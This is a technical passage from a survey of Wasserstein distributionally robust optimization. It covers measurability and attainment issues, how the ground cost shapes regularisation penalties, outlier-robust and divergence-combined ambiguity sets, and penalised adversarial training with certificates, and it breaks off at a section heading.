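$$c\big((x_1,x_2),(y_1,y_2)\big) = \begin{cases} 101 + |x_1 - y_1| & \text{if } x_2 = y_2, \\ 100 + |x_1 - y_1| + |x_2 - y_2| & \text{if } x_2 \ne y_2, \end{cases}$$

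and let $c$ be 0 when the points coincide. This is a genuine metric. All distances between different points lie between 100 and 102, so a detour through a third point always costs more than the direct route.

As noted earlier, with a limit of 101 on every move, the expected supremum of the loss is 0 but the worst-case risk is 1. Every crossing has a transport cost above 101, but the largest cost can be made as close to 101 as desired by choosing the coupling.

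We can construct such a coupling by dividing the left edge into $n$ equal segments and sending each point across while swapping the two halves of its segment. The result is uniform on the right edge, and every point moves vertically by $1/(2n)$, at a transport cost of $101 + 1/(2n)$.

No coupling attains the infimum of 101. The cost of crossing approaches 101 as the slant of the route shrinks, but it is 102 when the route is horizontal, so $c$ is not lower semicontinuous in the ordinary topology of the square. Using $c$ itself to define the topology would make $c$ continuous, but the space would no longer be Polish, because it would contain uncountably many points at least 100 apart and therefore have no countable dense subset.

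Zhang and colleagues rule out such a gap for finite continuous costs on Polish spaces. They take couplings whose largest cost is at most $\rho + 1/n$ and extract a subsequence that converges weakly to a coupling $\pi$. For each fixed $m$, the set of moves that cost at most $\rho + 1/m$ is closed and eventually contains all the mass of these couplings, so it also contains all the mass of $\pi$. This holds for every $m$, so $\pi$ moves no mass at a cost above $\rho$. This version of the argument uses only that the sets are closed, so lower semicontinuity of the cost is enough.

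A strict limit avoids the problem without assuming continuity. If the infimum is below $\rho$, some coupling has its largest cost below $\rho$, and the equality then follows from the interchangeability principle alone. In the example, both sides of the equality are 0 when the strict limit is 101 or less and 1 when it is higher. The distinction between strict and non-strict limits doesn't matter for a positive average budget, because the worst-case risk is concave in the budget and therefore continuous there, whereas it can jump under a limit on every move.

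### Attaining the worst case

The expected supremum may equal the worst-case risk even though no distribution in the ball attains it. Suppose all the data are at 0.5 on the real line, $\epsilon = 1$, and the loss is $z$ for $0 \le z < 1$ and 0 elsewhere. The adversary can make the loss as close to 1 as desired by moving the data to just below 1, but moving them to 1 makes the loss 0. The expected supremum and the worst-case risk are therefore both 1, and no attack achieves this value.

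If the loss at 1 were 1 instead of 0, it would be upper semicontinuous, and moving the data to 1 would be a worst-case attack. Every upper semicontinuous loss in Euclidean space has a worst-case attack under a pointwise budget. The 0-1 loss doesn't require upper semicontinuity, because its supremum over the reachable points equals 1 only if at least one of those points is an error. For any Borel error region, measurable selection then combines these errors into one attack.

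The size of a robustness guarantee is the same whether or not an attack attains the worst case. Attainment matters for describing the worst attack or proving that an equilibrium exists. With an average budget, upper semicontinuity is not enough to ensure attainment, as in the earlier example with the loss $\max(0, z-1)$.

### Where measurability matters

Measurability is rarely a concern for a neural network trained on a finite dataset, because the expectations are finite sums and the loss is usually continuous in the input. Even under the population distribution, a binary classifier that thresholds a continuous score has one open decision region and one closed one, and both have Borel expansions in Euclidean space.

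#### Theorems about all classifiers

Measurability is a real difficulty in theorems that range over every possible classifier. To prove that a most robust classifier exists, Awasthi and colleagues take a sequence of regions whose adversarial risks approach the lowest possible value and construct a limiting region. They then tidy up its boundary by removing all points within $\epsilon$ of the complement and expanding what is left. Borel sets don't suit this argument because the expansion of a Borel set may not be Borel, and analytic sets don't because the complement of an analytic set may not be analytic. They therefore use universally measurable sets and state that, in Euclidean space, the expansion of a universally measurable set is also universally measurable. The published version of their paper made the same claim for arbitrary metric spaces, but the extended version withdraws it.

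The proof of the Euclidean claim also has a problem. It uses the map $(h,x) \mapsto (h,x+h)$, where $h$ is a perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$, and includes the assertion that the image of all pairs with $x$ in $A$ is the set of all pairs of a perturbation and a point in the expansion. But if $A$ contains only the origin, the image contains only the pairs $(h,h)$.

The half-cylinder shows that no other proof from the usual axioms of set theory can succeed in three dimensions. Kurt Gödel's work implies that these axioms, if consistent, can't disprove the existence of a set in the plane that is the complement of an analytic set and has a projection onto a line that is not Lebesgue measurable. Such a set is universally measurable, and bending it around the axis would give a universally measurable region whose expansion is not. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate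 Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) states a corresponding theorem for suprema of universally measurable functions, and the same objection applies to it.

Without the disputed theorem, only the tidying of the boundary needs a different justification. If the regions in the sequence are Borel sets, their limit is too, because its construction uses only countable unions and intersections. The expansions of the limit and of its complement are then analytic, and the proof that the limit attains the lowest risk among Borel classifiers remains valid. That proof requires at least one of the two classes to have a density, an assumption the original version omitted. Frank and Niles-Weed's equality between the expected supremum and the worst case over a $W_\infty$ ball is for Borel functions, so it does not depend on the disputed theorem.

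#### Robust decisions over time

A Markov decision process models decisions over several stages. In state $s$ a decision maker chooses an action $a$, pays a cost $g_t(s,a)$ and moves to a random next state. In the robust version, the distribution of the next state may be any $Q$ within a Wasserstein ball of radius $r(s,a) > 0$ around a nominal distribution $P_{s,a}$. Let $v_t(s)$ be the lowest total cost that the decision maker can guarantee from stage $t$ onwards, with a value of zero after the last stage. Then

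$$v_t(s) = \inf_a \Big\{ g_t(s,a) + \sup_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[v_{t+1}(S')\big] \Big\},$$

where $S'$ is the next state. The function $v_{t+1}$ plays the part of the loss, and it is itself an infimum over actions. When states and actions are continuous, as for a robot's position and the force on its motors, $v_{t+1}$ need not be Borel measurable even if all the costs are. The sets where it lies below a given level are analytic, which makes it lower semi-analytic.

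Taking a supremum of such a function is risky in general, because it involves projecting complements of analytic sets, and these projections may not be measurable. Earlier work often avoided the issue by assuming finitely or countably many states. Zhang and colleagues show that a transport cost $d^p$ removes the need for this assumption. With $\rho(s,a) = r(s,a)^p$, the dual formula gives

$$v_t(s) = \inf_{a,\;\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ g_t(s,a) + \lambda\rho(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{P_{s,a}}\Big[\sup_{s'} \big\{ v_{t+1}(s') - \lambda\, d(S,s')^p \big\}\Big] \Big\},$$

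where $S$ is the next state under the nominal distribution. The supremum is lower semicontinuous in $S$, since the penalty varies continuously, and is therefore Borel measurable. Averaging over $S$ and minimising over $a$ and $\lambda$ make $v_t$ lower semi-analytic again, so the argument can continue one stage back. It covers Borel subsets of Polish spaces as state and action spaces, provided that the nominal distribution depends on $(s,a)$ in a Borel measurable way, the feasible state-action pairs form an analytic set, and the costs and radii are lower semi-analytic, with the costs bounded below.

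## How the choice of ground cost decides which shifts count

The ground cost determines which distributions lie in the ball, and therefore which shifts a robust model has to withstand. The dual formula for worst-case risk holds for almost any ground cost, so it doesn't help a modeller choose one.

### The cost has to keep up with the loss

Squared loss has an infinite worst-case risk over every $W_1$ ball of positive radius, so this risk can't be used to tell a good model from a bad one. It is infinite because the opponent can move a tiny mass very far. With a radius of 0.01, for example, the opponent can move one millionth of the mass 10,000 units farther from zero, which adds at least 100 to the average of $x^2$.

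The ground cost must grow at least as fast as the loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives the sufficient condition that the absolute value of the loss at $z$ is at most $C(1 + \|z\|^p)$ for some constant $C$, where $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. Squared loss therefore needs $p \ge 2$.

A modeller who wants to keep $W_1$ can instead restrict the data to a bounded range or use a loss that grows linearly, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the range is $[-M, M]$ and all the mass starts at 0, the worst-case average of $x^2$ is $\rho M$ (for $\rho \le M$). With $\rho = 0.1$, this is 1 for $M = 10$ and 10 for $M = 100$, so the result depends as much on the assumed range $M$ as on the radius $\rho$.

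The ground cost need not be a power of a distance. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study costs that are zero for moves up to a pointwise budget $\epsilon$ and rise beyond it. In the four-point example, where the inputs lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 from the boundary, suppose that moves up to 0.1 have zero cost and that longer moves have a cost equal to the distance beyond 0.1. The point at 0.1 then crosses the boundary at zero cost, and an average budget of 0.025 is just enough to move the point at 0.2 across, so the error is 0.5. Under a strict limit of 0.1 on every move, the error would be 0.25 because only the point at 0.1 could cross.

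### The norm becomes a penalty on the weights

For linear models, we can calculate the effect of the ground cost exactly. Let the loss be $\psi(y\langle w, x\rangle)$ for a classifier with weights $w$ and labels $\pm 1$, or $\psi(\langle w, x\rangle - y)$ for a regression, where $\psi$ is a convex function of one variable with Lipschitz constant $L$. The ground cost is a norm $\|x - x'\|$ on the inputs, and labels can't change. The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $\langle w, u\rangle$ over all $u$ with $\|u\| \le 1$, so it is the most that moving an input by a distance of 1 can change the prediction $\langle w, x\rangle$.

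Moving an input a distance $t$ changes the prediction by at most $t\|w\|_*$ and the $L$-Lipschitz loss by at most $Lt\|w\|_*$. The risk therefore increases by at most $\rho L\|w\|_*$ over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$.

To see that the opponent can achieve this, take a unit vector $u$ with $\langle w, u\rangle = \|w\|_*$, and move a small mass $q$ from one data point by $\rho/q$ along $u$ or $-u$. The prediction for that mass changes by $\rho\|w\|_*/q$. A convex function is steepest far out, so in one of the two directions the slope of $\psi$ approaches $L$ in absolute value. As $q$ shrinks, the average loss therefore rises by an amount that tends to $q \cdot L\rho\|w\|_*/q = \rho L\|w\|_*$. Hence

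$$\sup_{Q \,:\, W_1(P,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(w, Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(w, Z)] + \rho\, L\, \|w\|_*.$$

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, use this equality to reinterpret regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. The penalty equals the extra risk that an opponent with a transport budget can cause.

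The equality requires a convex Lipschitz $\psi$ and inputs that can take any value in $\mathbb{R}^n$. If either condition fails, the right side may be only an upper bound. For example, if the loss is capped at 1, the worst-case risk can't exceed 1, even when the right side does. For a bounded input, suppose a single feature lies in $[0,1]$ and the only data point is $x = 1$ with label 1. The weight is 2, and the loss is the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y\langle w,x\rangle)$. The opponent does the most damage by moving a fraction $\rho$ of the mass to 0, where the loss is 1. The worst-case risk is therefore $\rho$, but the formula gives $2\rho$.

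#### Lasso and ridge

The table shows the penalty for weights $w = (3, 4)$ under three norms.

| Norm in the ground cost | The opponent's best move | Dual norm | $\Vert w\Vert_*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Along $w$ | Euclidean | 5 |
| Maximum | Change all features equally | Sum of absolute values | 7 |
| Sum of absolute values | Change only the feature with the largest weight | Maximum | 4 |

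The lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, so it corresponds to the maximum norm, under which changing every feature by 0.1 has the same ground cost as changing one feature by 0.1. Spreading weight over many features makes a model more vulnerable to such shifts. A hundred weights of 0.1 and a single weight of 1 both have a Euclidean penalty of 1, but their lasso penalties are 10 and 1. This explains in terms of shifts why the lasso favours models with few features.

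Ridge regression penalises the squared Euclidean norm, which the formula doesn't produce. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that, for every radius, some ridge weight still gives the same classifier as the unsquared Euclidean penalty. In *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) obtain the squared penalty directly by imposing a martingale constraint on the opponent, which requires the mass that leaves a data point to have that point as its average destination.

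For squared loss, it is easy to see why this works. Let $\Delta$ be the random displacement of an input, with mean zero at every data point. The cross term in the square then averages to zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\langle w, X + \Delta\rangle - Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\langle w, X\rangle - Y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\langle w, \Delta\rangle^2\big].$$

If the average of $\|\Delta\|_2^2$ is at most $\rho$, the last term is at most $\rho\|w\|_2^2$, and random moves back and forth along $w$ attain this bound. So ridge regression protects against an opponent who can add zero-mean noise to each input but not shift it systematically. A new scanner that makes every image brighter violates the zero-mean constraint.

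#### Squared loss and quantiles

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, calculate the worst case for squared loss over $W_p$ balls with $p$ between 2 and infinity and labels fixed. Let $e_i$ be the absolute error on data point $i$, and $r$ the radius. The worst-case risk is

$$\sup_{t} \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \big(e_i + t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2 \quad\text{with } t_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p \le r^p.$$

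The opponent gives each input its own pointwise budget $t_i$, subject to a limit on their $p$-th powers. At $p = \infty$ all the budgets equal $r$, which is ordinary adversarial training. At $p = 2$ the best budgets are proportional to the errors, and the worst-case risk is the square of

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i^2} + r\|w\|_*.$$

Minimising this with the maximum norm as ground norm is a known method, the square-root lasso.

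Suppose two data points have errors 1 and 7, with $\|w\|_* = 1$ and $r = 1$. The ordinary risk is 25. Equal budgets of 1 raise it to $(2^2 + 8^2)/2 = 34$, while a $W_2$ adversary raises it to 36 by using budgets of 0.2 and 1.4. For every $p$ in this range, Stefansson and colleagues find that zero weights are optimal when the radius is large enough. When there are more features than data points, the optimal weights at a small enough radius are the smallest ones that fit the data exactly.

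Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of the outcome, for example the level that demand exceeds only 10% of the time. For the quantile level $\alpha$, its check loss charges $\alpha$ per unit when the outcome is above the prediction and $1 - \alpha$ per unit when it is below. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, let both inputs and outcomes move and show that the robust problem has the same optimal value as ordinary quantile regression with the penalty

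$$c_{\alpha,p}\; r\; \|(w, -1)\|_*.$$

The entry $-1$ is there because the outcome moves too. At the 90% quantile, the factor $c_{\alpha,p}$ is 0.9 for $p = 1$, 0.3 for $p = 2$ and 0.18 for $p = \infty$.

The penalised problem also gives the right weights, but for $p > 1$ its intercept needs a correction, so adding the penalty alone does not give the robust model. At the 90% quantile with $p = 2$, the robust intercept is higher than the penalised one by about $1.33\, r\,\|(w,-1)\|_*$. Zhang, Mao and Wang also prove that, for $p > 1$, the check loss is the only convex loss, up to scaling and shifting, for which the worst case always adds a fixed multiple of the radius once the intercept is optimised.

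### The price of changing a label

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use the ground cost

$$\|x - x'\| + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}$$

for classification, where $\kappa$ is the price of switching a label. If $\kappa$ is infinite, only the inputs can shift. Every distribution in the ball then has the same label frequencies as the training data, which excludes label shift altogether. If $\kappa$ is finite, the opponent can flip the labels of up to a fraction $\rho/\kappa$ of the data.

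For example, a classifier with $\|w\|_* = 1$ that labels every training point correctly with $y\langle w,x\rangle = 3$ has a hinge loss of 0. Flipping a label raises the loss on that point to 4, while moving inputs raises the average loss by at most 1 per unit of budget. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst cases are as follows.

| $\kappa$ | Labels flipped | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | None | 0.1 |
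| 4 | None needed | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 4 |

A label flip raises the hinge loss more when the classifier is confident, because the loss after a flip is one plus the original margin. A low $\kappa$ therefore discourages large margins, which is sensible when annotators make mistakes. The usual penalties correspond to an infinite $\kappa$, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues criticise them for treating every recorded label as exact.

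A finite label-flipping cost $\kappa$ can have the same effect as an infinite one. For a linear classifier without an intercept, moving an input from $x$ to $-x$ has the same effect on the loss as flipping its label, and it costs $2\|x\|$. If $\kappa$ is at least twice the largest input norm, the opponent gains nothing by flipping labels.

In regression, the corresponding cost is $\|x - x'\| + \kappa|y - y'|$, and the penalty becomes $\rho L \max(\|w\|_*, 1/\kappa)$. When $\|w\|_*$ is below $1/\kappa$, the opponent does the most damage by changing only the outcomes, and the penalty doesn't depend on the weights. A small $\kappa$ can therefore remove the regularisation of small weights.

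Even with a finite $\kappa$, a change in class frequencies can have a high transport cost. If positive cases rise from 10% to 20% of the data and the new ones resemble the old, a tenth of the probability mass has to change its label and also move from the negative inputs to the positive ones. Flipping the labels of a tenth of the data without moving the inputs has a lower transport cost, although it would be much more unusual in practice.

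### When distance does not match meaning

The norms in these formulas are convenient, but they often don't reflect how much a change affects an input's meaning. In a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, a faint grey haze that changes every pixel by 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 2.8 but doesn't change which digit the image shows. Painting seven black pixels white has a length of 2.6 and can turn a 1 into a 7. The maximum norm puts these two changes in the sensible order, at 0.1 and 1, but it also assigns 1 to shifting a sharp-edged digit sideways by one pixel, which doesn't change its meaning either.

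Text has no conventional ground cost. Counting changed words can misjudge how much the meaning changes. Deleting "no" from "the scan shows no tumour" changes one word and reverses the diagnosis, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. Distances between the vectors that a language model assigns to sentences may do better, but they depend on which model is used.

A different problem arises even when the distance between individual points is reasonable. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are at 0 on some scale and a subgroup of 10% is at 50. Compare three changes:

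- A new scanner shifts every measurement up by 1, so $W_1$ is 1.
- The subgroup grows from 10% to 20% of patients, so $W_1$ is $0.1 \times 50 = 5$.
- A software fault records 1% of the patients, all from the main group, at $-1000$, so $W_1$ is 10.

The subgroup's growth is perhaps the most ordinary of the three shifts, but a ball large enough to include it also lets every measurement drift by 5. The fault causes a similar problem if it affects the training data, because the ball then needs a radius of at least 10 to include the correct distribution, and the adversary can choose any other distribution within that radius.

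### Learned ground costs

*Distributionally Robust Learning* and an earlier paper on cost selection both replace the fixed norm by one learned from data. The idea, as *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains it, is to make a move expensive if it strongly affects the model's performance. *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) uses a Mahalanobis distance,

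$$d_\Lambda(x,x') = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top \Lambda\, (x-x')},$$

and chooses the matrix $\Lambda$ so that similar pairs of examples are close together and dissimilar pairs stay apart.

If $\Lambda$ is invertible, the dual norm is $\sqrt{w^\top \Lambda^{-1} w}$. If the transport cost of moving a feature rises tenfold, its weight enters the penalty at a tenth of its size. Setting a high cost for features that separate the classes therefore lets the model rely on them, and the penalty falls mainly on the other features.

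Learning the distance this way gives up protection against changes in the features that look important in training. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does, grass will count as a distinguishing feature, and removing it will have a high transport cost. Cows on a beach then lie far outside the ball, although a modeller would worry about exactly this kind of shift. The method also needs reliable judgements of similarity. *Distributionally Robust Learning* describes a version that allows for some wrong pairs, but it can't correct a misleading pattern that all the pairs share.

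### Several separate budgets

A single transport budget lets an opponent concentrate the entire shift in one place. In *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) divide the space into regions and limit the transport cost of the mass that starts in each one. They argue that, with many samples from a uniform distribution, sampling error is spread almost evenly across the space, so a distribution that differs from the data in only one region is implausible.

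The dual formula then has a separate multiplier for each region. In the four-point example, a single budget of 0.1 allows an error of 0.55. Suppose we split that budget into 0.05 for the two points near the boundary and 0.05 for the two farther out. In the near region, the opponent can move all of the mass at 0.1 and half of the mass at 0.2, for an error of 0.375. In the far region, it can move a mass of 0.1 from the point at 0.5. The total error falls to 0.475.

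The modeller must choose the regions and their budgets, and a real shift may well be concentrated in one region. Papagoudis and Boskos set the budgets by simulation and leave an analytical finite-sample guarantee to later work.

*Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) instead gives a separate budget to each component of the data, such as the disturbance acting on each robot in a team. Its guarantees assume that the components are independent, which is plausible for separate robots but false for the pixels of an image. One version of the ambiguity set contains only distributions with independent components. This set is generally not convex, because a mixture of two such distributions usually has dependent components. The other version is convex and has a dual formula for a much broader class of losses, but it also includes some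 distributions with dependent components.

A modeller may also have several datasets and not know which one resembles the target. *Harnessing Heterogeneous Data for Conditional Optimization via Optimal Transport* (2026) includes a set of distributions whose weighted sum of transport distances to all the datasets is at most a given radius. When the transport distance is $W_1$ and there are two datasets of equal weight, the triangle inequality implies that the set is empty unless the radius is at least half the distance between the datasets. Adding a very different dataset therefore forces the modeller to use a larger radius.

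### Balls that ignore outliers

Corrupted training data require another change. According to Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, a few outliers can make the excess risk of ordinary Wasserstein DRO arbitrarily large even in simple regressions. Excess risk is the amount by which the learned model does worse than the best model on the clean distribution. They replace the Wasserstein distance by

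$$W_p^\delta(P,Q) = \inf_{P' \,:\, \mathrm{TV}(P,P') \le \delta} W_p(P', Q),$$

which first discards the fraction $\delta$ of the mass that contributes most to the transport cost. In the hospital example with $\delta = 1\%$, the faulty records no longer add anything to the distance between the corrupted data and the correct distribution.

On its own, this would be too permissive. An opponent could place a mass of $\delta$ anywhere at no cost, so any unbounded loss would have an infinite worst-case risk. Nietert and colleagues therefore admit only distributions that satisfy a moment condition, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction. For $W_1$ and $d$-dimensional data, the excess risk is then at most a constant times

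$$L^*\big(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\delta}\big),$$

where $L^*$ is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss. With 1% outliers in 100 dimensions, the second term is 1, as large as the greatest standard deviation allowed for a single feature. If the loss depends only on $k$ linear features of the data, a version of the method replaces $d$ by $k$.

The drawback is that the modeller must know bounds on the share of outliers and on the spread of the clean data. The bound on the spread can also exclude real people. A subgroup of 1% at a distance of 50 from everyone else produces a variance of about 25 along that direction, so a variance limit of 1 rules it out just as it would a recording error, and the modeller can't distinguish the two from the data alone.

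### Combining transport with reweighting

Reweighting suits a growing subgroup, and transport suits a new scanner. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) combines the two by defining

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P) = \inf_{\eta} \big\{ D(\eta\,\|\,P) + T_c(\eta, Q) \big\},$$

where $D$ is a divergence such as Kullback-Leibler and $T_c$ is the optimal transport cost. The opponent first reweights the data to get an intermediate distribution $\eta$ and then moves the mass of $\eta$ to produce $Q$. The table applies this to the three changes at the hospital, with distance as the ground cost and $P$ as the distribution before the change.

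| Change | $W_1$ | $W_1$ after discarding 1% | Kullback-Leibler | Kullback-Leibler combined with transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every measurement rises by 1 | 1 | 0.99 | infinite | 1 |
| Subgroup grows from 10% to 20% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 1% of records move to $-1000$ | 10 | 0 | infinite | 10 |

The combined divergence is small for both the new scanner and the growing subgroup, but it does nothing to limit the effect of outliers. Discarding mass limits that effect but doesn't help with the other two shifts.

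For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Birrell and Shen state the dual formula

$$\sup_{Q \,:\, D^c(Q\|P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \Big\{ \lambda\rho + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[ e^{\ell_\lambda(X)/\lambda} \big] \Big\}.$$

It contains the same robust surrogate loss $\ell_\lambda$ as before, but the exponential gives more weight to data points where that loss is high. At $\lambda = 1$, a point with a surrogate loss of 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a surrogate loss of 0. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* reports that adding sets of this kind to three existing adversarial training methods improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

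Combining transport with a divergence has its own drawbacks. Mislabelled examples often have the highest losses, so they may receive the largest weights. Reweighting can't add a subgroup that is missing from the training data. The two parts of the sum also have different units. Switching from metres to centimetres makes the transport part a hundred times larger but leaves the divergence unchanged, so no change of radius restores the original set, whereas in an ordinary $W_1$ ball multiplying the radius by 100 would. Birrell and Shen's statistical guarantees for the combined sets cover only classification.

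*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) achieves a similar combination by attaching a weight to each data point and transporting the point and its weight together. If the weights only need to average 1 across the dataset, the opponent can shift weight from one point to another. If they must average 1 at every data point, each point keeps its total mass and the opponent can only move that mass.

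### Sets without a ground cost

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, object that a designed or learned cost helps only when the modeller knows the relevant geometry or can learn it reliably. They define the set directly through the losses. A distribution $Q$ belongs to it if

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)] \le r \quad\text{for every allowed } \theta,$$

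and if its second moment is below a fixed bound. This needs no distance between images or sentences, and it works for data that mix numbers and categories. Since there is one constraint for every possible model, they enforce only a random sample of the constraints, which makes the computed set somewhat too large.

The definition suits errors from a limited sample, where the losses of all models should be close to their true values. It is less suitable for real changes in the population, because it excludes any shift that raises the loss of some allowed model by more than $r$. If even one model in the class fails on brighter images, the set excludes brighter images for all the other models too.

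## Training against the worst-case distribution

After choosing the ground cost, the modeller must find the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the worst-case risk. The dual formula requires a search, at every training sample, for the point $z$ that maximises the loss minus the transport penalty. A solver can do this exactly for some simple losses. A neural network's loss usually has many local maxima in $z$, and a search that stops at the wrong one underestimates the risk.

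### Fixing the multiplier instead of the radius

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid this problem by making the multiplier $\lambda$ large. They fix $\lambda$ in advance and minimise the average robust surrogate loss

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z \big\{ \ell(\theta,z) - \lambda \|z - x_i\|_2^2 \big\}.$$

Each training step has three parts:

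1. Draw a training sample $x$.
2. Starting from $x$, move $z$ by gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta,z) - \lambda\|z-x\|_2^2$.
3. Take a gradient step in $\theta$ that lowers the ordinary loss at the point $\hat z$ where the ascent ended.

In classification, only the input moves, not the label. The third step can treat $\hat z$ as a constant, even though it depends on $\theta$, because the objective is flat in $z$ at its maximum, so a small shift in $\hat z$ does not change the objective to first order.

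The modeller no longer sets the radius directly. A larger $\lambda$ makes the samples move less, but the modeller learns the radius that the model trained against only afterwards, by averaging the squared distances that the samples moved.

#### The concavity threshold

Suppose that the gradient of the loss in $z$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, so that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $L$ in any direction. The squared distance has curvature 2 in every direction. The objective of the ascent therefore has curvature at most $L - 2\lambda$, and it is strongly concave whenever

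$$\lambda > \frac{L}{2}.$$

It then has a single maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it geometrically.

Papers differ by a factor of 2 in how large the multiplier must be. The theorems of Sinha and colleagues require a multiplier above $L$, because they assume only that the ground cost has curvature of at least 1, as half the squared distance does. Their experiments use the full squared distance, for which a multiplier above $L/2$ is enough.

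Above the threshold, training converges about as fast as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. After $T$ steps, the average squared gradient of the robust objective is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus an error proportional to the tolerance of the inner search, which more training steps do not remove.

Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) have gradients that jump, so in general no finite $L$ exists and no $\lambda$ is large enough. Finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit.

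### The certificate

As shown earlier, $\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda(X)]$ is an upper bound on the worst-case risk for any multiplier $\lambda$ and budget $\rho$. Above the threshold, gradient ascent computes this bound reliably, so it becomes a usable certificate. It is exact at one budget. Let $T(x)$ be the maximiser for the sample $x$, and let $\hat\rho$ be the average of $\|T(X)-X\|_2^2$. The definition of the surrogate loss gives

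$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,T(X))] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\lambda(X)] + \lambda\hat\rho.$$

The moved samples form a distribution within transport cost $\hat\rho$ of $P$, and their average loss equals the certificate at $\rho = \hat\rho$, so no smaller certificate would be valid at that value of $\rho$.

For example, let half the data be at $-1$ and half at 1, with the loss $\tfrac12 z^2$ and $\lambda = 1$. The curvature is $L = 1$, so $\lambda$ is above the threshold. Each sample moves to twice its value, which gives $\hat\rho = 1$ and an average surrogate loss of 1.

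| Budget $\rho$ | Certificate, $\rho + 1$ | Exact worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

This certificate covers a ball around the training sample. To extend it to the population the sample came from, Sinha and colleagues add a sampling-error term that can be very large for deep networks. A modeller can also compute the bound on a separate test set, and it then holds for a ball around the test points.

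### What the MNIST experiment showed

In 2017, Sinha and colleagues used their penalised method to train a small convolutional network with smooth activations on the MNIST digits, with 15 ascent steps per sample and $\lambda \approx 0.37$. They compared the method with ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training whose pointwise budget was $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$. Every network classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. The penalised method made the fewest errors under small attacks, whether the attack limited the Euclidean or the maximum norm.

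At this $\lambda$, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training points. A strict certificate needs the true maximum at every point, which was not guaranteed for the other 2%. When Sinha and colleagues halved $\lambda$ to train against larger perturbations, concavity failed at more than 10% of the points and the differences between the methods shrank. Compared with methods trained against large maximum-norm perturbations, the penalised method did better under imperceptible attacks and worse under large ones. They acknowledge that for large perturbations their method is a heuristic like the others.

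### The adversary that the threshold leaves

The condition that makes the search easy also limits how far a sample can move. At the maximum, the gradient of the loss balances the gradient of the penalty, so the sample has moved a distance of

$$\|\hat z - x\|_2 = \frac{\|\nabla_z \ell(\theta,\hat z)\|_2}{2\lambda}.$$

If the loss has Lipschitz constant $G$ and $\lambda$ exceeds $L/2$, each sample moves less than $G/L$. With $G = 10$ and $L = 1000$, that is less than 0.01.

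Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) object in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that real networks have such a large $L$ that a multiplier above the threshold pulls every perturbed sample back to its starting point, making robust training almost the same as ordinary training. Even the Lipschitz constant of a network's output is NP-hard to compute, and known upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, are on the order of $10^6$. Curvature is generally even harder to bound.

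A global bound on curvature can overstate the $\lambda$ needed to make the inner maximization concave. On MNIST, a $\lambda$ of 0.37 was enough at 98% of the points, so the curvature there was at most 0.74. But the network was small and smooth and the images were easy, whereas standard image classifiers use ReLUs. For these classifiers, a modeller who wants a strong adversary has to use a $\lambda$ below the threshold, where ascent from each sample may end at a poor local maximum.

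### Wasted transport

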